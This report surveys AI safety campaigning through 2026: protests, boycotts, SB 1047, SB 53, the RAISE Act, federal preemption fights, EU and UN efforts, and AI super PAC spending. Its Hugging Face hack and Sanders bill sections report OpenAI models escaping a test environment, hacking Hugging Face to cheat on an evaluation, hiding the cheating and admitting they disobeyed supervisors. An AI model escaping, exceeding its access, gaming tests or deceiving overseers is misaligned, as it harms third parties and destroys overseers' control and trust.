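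PauseAI UK has a better candidate for a concrete result. In June 2025 it protested outside DeepMind, and in August it published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before releasing it. Miller notes that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway. But a small group can plausibly win a demand like this, because the company had made a specific promise that it could keep with little effort, and politicians had signed the complaint.

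The march of 17 September did not prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown. He made that call before Barmann (2026) announced the march in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, and the march was partly a response to him.

### The QuitGPT boycott

Unlike marchers, customers who join a boycott can take away a company's revenue. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first largely because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems just after the government had fallen out with Anthropic.

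The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. QuitGPT claimed that more than a million people had taken part, but this included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign. Neither figure measures cancelled subscriptions. Users can delete the app and keep paying, or reinstall it later, and most ChatGPT users paid nothing to begin with.

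Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. That is a faster and clearer response than any march has had. But AI researchers, including some at OpenAI, were pressing for it as well as customers, and the people who switched to Claude moved their money from one frontier company to another. A boycott like this can punish a company for a particular decision, but it gives customers no reason to expect a say in the next one, and it would struggle to slow the industry because the company's competitors gain from it.

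### How a small protest might have a large effect

Organisers hope to get attention, recruit members and persuade politicians that an issue will matter to voters, because a few hundred people cannot force a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to do anything.

Attention is the easiest of these to get. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* all covered the 300-person protest in London in February. Protest can also give people who are already frightened something to do. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. PauseAI UK's strategy depends on people like her. Miller expects AI's own progress, rather than protests, to convince most of the public that AI is dangerous, and he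 wants an organisation ready to turn that alarm into pressure.

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, gave a similar account in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in mid-2025. It listed five things that movements need: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It thought that AI had not yet had its trigger, and that people were more infatuated with their chatbots than afraid of them. It also thought that a trigger mainly amplifies movements that already exist. The events of September 2026 fit this well. PauseAI UK already had a sign-up page and a name that people searched for, so it gained tens of thousands of supporters, and by November it could apparently fill a street. But the five conditions come from past movements, including famous successes, and it is hard to tell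 in advance when enough of them are present.

Researchers have measured the effects of protests about other issues. This is difficult because people protest where opinion is already moving, so a town with a big march might have changed its vote without one. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the weather to address this problem in a 2013 study of the Tea Party, the American conservative movement. Several hundred thousand people attended Tea Party rallies on 15 April 2009, but rain kept people at home in some places. The study compared places that were equally likely to have rain. Those that stayed dry had a stronger local movement afterwards and more Republican votes in 2010. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote. Members of Congress from districts that stayed dry also voted more conservatively.

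In a 2020 study, Omar Wasow found that nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 pushed civil rights into newspapers and speeches in Congress, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Nearby counties increased their Democratic presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5%. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted towards crime and disorder. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, perhaps enough to decide the election.

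Although these are good reasons to think that protest can change politics, they are weak evidence that AI protest has done so. Both movements were hundreds of times larger than AI protests and could reward or punish one of two parties, whereas PauseAI is strictly non-partisan. There is little research on AI protest itself. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This may help organisers choose slogans, but it doesn't measure what a march achieves.

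Miller sketches two ways in which PauseAI UK might succeed. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, 20 in every parliamentary constituency, lobby as relentlessly as the American sugar industry. In the other, an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause. The reader who disputed Miller's growth figures gave the second path rough odds of 0.5%, based on a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of a large enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government then acts. These odds are guesses, and they leave out smaller gains, such as the testing of Gemini 3 Pro, that may account for most of a small protest group's value. But even if the protests kept doubling every seven months, they would draw only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so bringing a million to Westminster depends heavily on a disaster.

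### The nuclear freeze

Organisers of the October walkout prefer a more encouraging precedent, the June 1982 march in New York for a nuclear freeze. The marchers wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Irreplaceable, experts called the idea naive.

The order of events gives little support to the group's claim that the two governments then stepped back from the brink. In November 1983, more than a year after the march, the United States began deploying new missiles in western Europe and the Soviet Union walked out of talks about them. Many historians regard that autumn as one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. The House of Representatives had passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. In 1984 Walter Mondale,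 who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to what came next. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against the bomb, argues that fear of the movement led Reagan's officials to soften their language and take arms control more seriously, and he cites their own recollections. Paul Lettow's account of Reagan puts more weight on the president's personal wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Others emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and the treaty of 1987 is hard to imagine without him. That treaty went further than a freeze in one respect, by abolishing a whole class of missiles. The political scientist David Meyer says politicians took up the freeze in diluted forms, which let them satisfy voters while the movement lost its force.

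The precedent supports a weaker claim than the one Irreplaceable makes. A mass movement probably made arms control harder for a hostile president to ignore, and an agreement followed five years later, when there was a willing partner in Moscow. Even that took far more than a march, since New England town meetings had endorsed the freeze before June 1982 and voters approved it that autumn in most of the states that put it on the ballot. AI campaigners have no movement on that scale, and many of them think they have less than five years.

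### Blockades and the argument over nonviolence

Stop AI thinks lawful marches are too weak a response to the danger of AI, so its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police have arrested some of them, and the prosecution gave the group publicity that the blockades alone had not. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which was representing the defendants, subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, and had the subpoena served while he was on stage at a public event. The news reached people who had never heard of Stop AI.

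Supporters of disruption say it also helps groups that never break the law, because moderates look more reasonable beside radicals. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about imaginary animal-rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group with radical tactics. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades would help PauseAI more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would.

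Social Change Lab's researchers found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and without a comparison group the researchers could not exclude other causes. Greater support for a charity also doesn't mean that a law will pass. In earlier experiments, Feinberg and Willer found that extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them. The two results are compatible, but they imply that radical groups may have to accept becoming less popular themselves to help moderate ones.

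Most AI groups have chosen not to take that chance. PauseAI UK says it is absolutely committed to nonviolence and tries to look measured, because it wants to recruit people who have never been to a protest. Pull the Plug also calls itself nonviolent. Even Extinction Rebellion, which blocked London's bridges in 2018, announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon at its December march, according to Mills.

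Stop AI faced the risk that disruption attracts people who want to go further in late 2025. One of its leaders said that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, had punched him in a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI acted responsibly, but for some days the best-known fact about the movement was that one of its founders might be dangerous. If Wasow's findings apply here, an attack would have shifted public debate from AI companies' conduct to their staff's safety.

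## What have campaigns won and lost in legislatures?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which became the first American bill on the safety of frontier models to reach a governor's desk. Three campaign groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped write it and lobbied for it. The sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality.

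The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training one, keep the ability to shut it down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from helping cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that did not comply.

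In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request, Wiener dropped a proposed state regulator from his bill, along with the threat of perjury charges for developers who lied about their safety plans. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most of the industry still opposed it. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, among the bill's public critics. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

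Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after campaigners had won majorities for it in both houses. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, so it would miss small models that might be just as dangerous. That is a fair point, but the most expensive models tend to acquire dangerous abilities first, and the threshold kept start-ups out of the bill. Nobody outside his office can say how much the lobbying influenced him. He did ask a panel of experts what a better law would contain.

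### What survived in California and New York

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have to disclose their ability to shut down a model but, unlike under SB 1047, would not be required to have it. The bill then still included yearly outside audits, which Newsom's experts had recommended in some form. The committee later listed the changes Wiener had made "to address opposition concerns": he had removed the audits and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and had raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

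OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state limits on transistors. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it at the end of that month.

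The law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek fines (California Governor's Office, 2025).

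SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for developers, so a company with a weak plan complies as long as it publishes and follows it. But published promises are useful to campaigners, as PauseAI UK found when it accused Google of breaking one.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way, though later in the process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. More than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul, asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's. They dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept a faster reporting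 deadline and a new state office to oversee developers.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100 million to train a model | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | None | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
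| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Campaigners deserve much of the credit for the fact that both laws exist, since they and a few legislators kept raising the subject when most of the industry wanted it dropped. The companies and the two governors had more influence over the content. Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 53 too if it had kept SB 1047's liability rules, so the choice may have been between a weak law and none.

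### The Hugging Face hack

SB 53 failed its first big test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, looking for answers that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents were involved. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. The law didn't require it to, because the reporting duty mostly covers incidents that injure people or come close to it.

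SB 1047 might well have covered the hack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. Hugging Face had opposed the bill, but on 3 August its chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI followed eighteen days later, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would then have to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI also asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Encode's Nathan Calvin welcomed the request but found the company's account of its past support "a little funny".

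Darren Kimura, a software executive and sceptic interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The argument is weaker here because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so smaller competitors would face them only if legislators later lowered that threshold. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the hack explains its timing much better than any campaign does, although campaigners had helped create the law that was there to amend.

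Newsom has moved in the same direction. In September he signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of independent assessment. Senator McNerney's office calls it the first such AI safety law in the country. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he also ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024. On 1 December he announced a further order to help agencies prepare for bills that have not yet passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) describes two likely bills, one to set the pace of AI development and another to mandate safety evaluations.

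Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, says he wants independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" in law. That would restore much of SB 1047 from two years ago. Several companies have been hacked since then. His proposal is still a plan, and the industry has stripped audits out of a Californian bill before.

California has not waited for new legislation. In November, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That month several safety charities also asked a San Francisco court to freeze new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. If either case succeeds, a judge will impose limits that legislators refused to pass.

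### The fight over state laws

Congress could override all the state laws through preemption, in which a national law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, says the plan would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

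Child-safety charities, unions, AI safety groups and country musicians who feared AI would copy their voices all fought the ban, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The campaigners plainly helped, but they had persuaded fewer senators than the margin suggests. A compromise between the ban's main backer, Ted Cruz, and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the night before, and once defeat was certain, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban.

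Republican leaders tried again that November to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Republican leader John Thune calling the measure "controversial" and saying both sides were "kind of dug in".

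President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can frighten legislators, and lawsuits are expensive to defend even for a state that expects to win. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving some authority with the states, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

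The next attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act published in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered campaigners something in return. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could override all three state laws on frontier developers, the third of which is from Illinois.

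Unions and consumer groups objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

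By refusing, the campaigners passed up twice-yearly audits, a stronger requirement than California or New York managed to keep. But a state law already in force is worth more than a draft that the companies could still weaken. OpenAI now describes state laws as a route to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

Congress had passed no preemption law by December 2026, so the state laws stood. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that preempting them will take votes from both parties. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects states to continue to have different rules but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

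### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more radical bill on 3 September 2026 and presented it three weeks later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning that the state would dissolve them.

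The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks".

Read literally, this definition describes products already on sale. The best public models of December 2026 match or beat most people, and often specialists, at programming, mathematics, medical diagnosis and persuasion, a broad range by any ordinary standard. They still do worse than people at some long and open-ended work, but the definition does not require them to outperform people or succeed at every task, and it does not specify which people to compare them with.

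The bill covers AI that can "match" human cognition, though some press reports mentioned only AI that "exceeds" it, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Casar presumably has something narrower in mind, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and an official who read the definition literally could start with chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Legislators could fix this by defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms leading human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

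The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what supporters fear, but no regulator can safely test for it directly. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Current models would probably fall under this ban too. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face hack and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. The bill could therefore stop much of today's frontier AI, not only future systems. Supporters of a freeze may welcome that, but a legislator could vote for the bill without realising it.

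Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a charity that seeks support from both parties, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democratic committee chairs may give it a hearing, but it has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

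Campaigners supplied the central idea of Sanders's bill, since the Future of Life Institute had been calling for a prohibition for almost a year. Sanders also cited the Hugging Face hack when he announced the bill. A bipartisan group of lawmakers had already cited the hack in support of a milder bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Neither bill had much political opportunity before the hack.

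### Europe's AI Act

European campaigners began earlier and were mostly concerned with other harms. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that November more than 100 organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, published joint demands for stronger protection of fundamental rights. The law the EU adopted in 2024 met several of these demands. It bans scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. It also lets people complain to a regulator. But campaigners did not get the full ban on live facial recognition that they wanted most, and police may still use it for listed purposes. Governments also exempted national security from the law.

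The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation, a position that suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, then the leading French and German developers. Civil society groups and researchers protested, and binding duties survived. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. ChatGPT's fame and the Parliament's stubbornness probably mattered more than the protests.

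A code of practice spells out how developers can meet these duties. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations helped draft it, but the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big developers had privileged access to the drafters. Rights groups also objected when a March 2025 draft made it optional for developers to assess risks such as discrimination. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also normally requires outside evaluators. So people worried about catastrophe got more from the code than people worried about discrimination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, although the Act binds all five.

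Since then European campaigners have mostly been defending earlier gains. In February 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November it proposed to simplify the AI Act, and more than 120 organisations objected. The Parliament and the member states nevertheless agreed in 2026 to delay the main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

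EU lawmakers rejected one change that campaigners had attacked, which would have let companies declare their own systems low-risk without registering them publicly. They also added a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without consent, after Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced such images in huge numbers. The timetable for the frontier AI rules did not change, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

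### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay in step with the Trump administration, and had published no draft by early 2026. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The British government largely controls what Parliament debates, so these supporters can embarrass ministers but cannot force a vote.

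Success is even harder to establish internationally. *AI and Civil Society*, by the global campaign alliance CIVICUS, claims that campaigners successfully advocated for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in UN talks. Its source is an interview from November 2024, when governments had not agreed to a ban, so campaigners had at most won support for one. CIVICUS's claim about Brazil is stronger. It credits civil society with getting a stronger, rights-based alternative to a bill that business preferred. Brazil's Senate passed a version in December 2024, but the lower house still had to approve it.

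No UN treaty limits frontier AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but neither can bind a government or a company. Campaigners now have unexpected support from technology executives, who urged the UN to act in September 2026, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). That same week Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Representative Ro Khanna urged him to agree on inspections and safety standards with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was in Washington on a state visit. The signatories of the red lines call had given governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement. Without the United States, governments are almost certain to miss that deadline.

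## Can voters and campaigners match the industry's political spending?

Most Americans favour rules for AI even when told that rules might slow its development. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Future of Life Institute got almost the same split in 2026 from a question that mentioned no downside to oversight, so omitting the downside may have mattered less than one would expect. Slower development is a vague drawback, though. About eight in ten people in Gallup's survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and someone who wants both rules and a US lead could support or oppose a bill that trades one for the other.

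Opinion on a pause is less settled. After the institute's open letter in 2023, the pollster YouGov told Americans that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported one. Between 58 and 61% did, depending on the version of the question. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities put a more neutral question to 2,444 adults and found 51% in favour and 25% against. These figures are out of date, but the gap between them is a reason to check a poll's wording before quoting it.

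People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust the government to control them. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Even so, 58% worried more that regulation would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

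These opinions affect elections only if people vote on them. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience. Someone who wants strict AI laws may still vote for a candidate who opposes them because she agrees with that candidate about rent and abortion. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue. Data centres did more than frontier models to bring AI into the campaign, since seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

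### Lobbyists, super PACs and advocacy groups

An industry can gain a lot from an issue that voters care little about, because its lobbyists work on it every day. In the first three months of 2026, 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying, or about $226,000 a day, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*. Big technology companies hired 307 lobbyists that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to the Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. In California, AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million on influencing policy in 2025, according to Kimelman's *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (2026).

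Election money mostly goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Americans for Financial Reform explains that these committees may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so they buy their own advertisements for or against candidates. Many of these advertisements do not mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries, advertisements from AI and crypto committees mostly promised to fight Donald Trump and support liberal policies. Voters cannot learn from such advertisements what policy the donors want.

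Both sides of the AI debate also run non-profit groups that can keep their donors secret. Build American AI, which opposes stricter regulation, paid for influencer posts on TikTok and Instagram without proper disclosure, according to Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a campaign group's press release that draws on WIRED reporting. On the other side, Public First Action had received $30 million from undisclosed sources by June 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, in addition to $20 million that Anthropic disclosed.

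### Who paid, and how they defend it

Two networks dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife together gave another $25 million, separately from the gift that provoked the QuitGPT boycott. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is its main known backer.

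| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | At least $12.9 million |
| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million (to 22 October) |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Largest expense | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The figures come from the writer Molly White's trackers, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. Leading the Future has advertised larger sums, saying that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the super PAC's own total for those months at a little over $50 million. The larger number included money raised by non-profits, and it was probably also useful as a warning to legislators.

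Meta built a third operation, mainly for state politics. It put more than $65 million into at least four committees, but they had spent only $1.9 million by June. White (2026) found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI committees of every kind spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, and that $50.2 million of this helped Democrats.

Committees favouring regulation outspent their opponents at first, by nearly $28 million to $22 million as of late June, according to figures Rogelberg cites. But most of the campaigners in this report could not have paid for any of that. Public First spent at least 22 times as much on Bores as PauseAI had spent on everything in its first three years. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and four of his employees at Anthropic gave more than $2 million between them. So supporters of stricter rules kept up largely because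 some of the people getting rich from AI agree with them.

The Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists, is closer to an ordinary campaign. It spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina.

Leading the Future says companies need one national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that the candidates it supports understand this and will help deliver a stronger economy. Anthropic defended giving $20 million to Public First Action by saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). The company barred the group from using the donation on elections, but with $20 million for educating the public, the group can spend more of its other money on politics.

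Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would suit its own business. They may be right, and its executives may also sincerely think those rules are necessary. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given to Public First Action, and the two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards, such as protections for children, and they mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state law.

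### The race for New York's 12th district

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Committees that favour regulation, including Public First, spent about $19 million to support him.

He lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with nearly all the votes counted (PoliticsNY, *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him and got that result. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he promised to pursue much the same regulation. He told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

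Money did not clearly decide this result in either direction. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning them not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to protect those who did. A state legislator in Ohio might well think about that $8 million before writing a bill like the RAISE Act. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write, so this effect could be large without appearing in any election result. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot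 Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### November, and the trouble with win rates

The networks became much more cautious after New York. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats.

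It spent the most on a competitive race in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The donations may have done Graham some harm, since they made the nickname easier to believe.

| Contest | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R), including her primary | Annie Andrews (D) |
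| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
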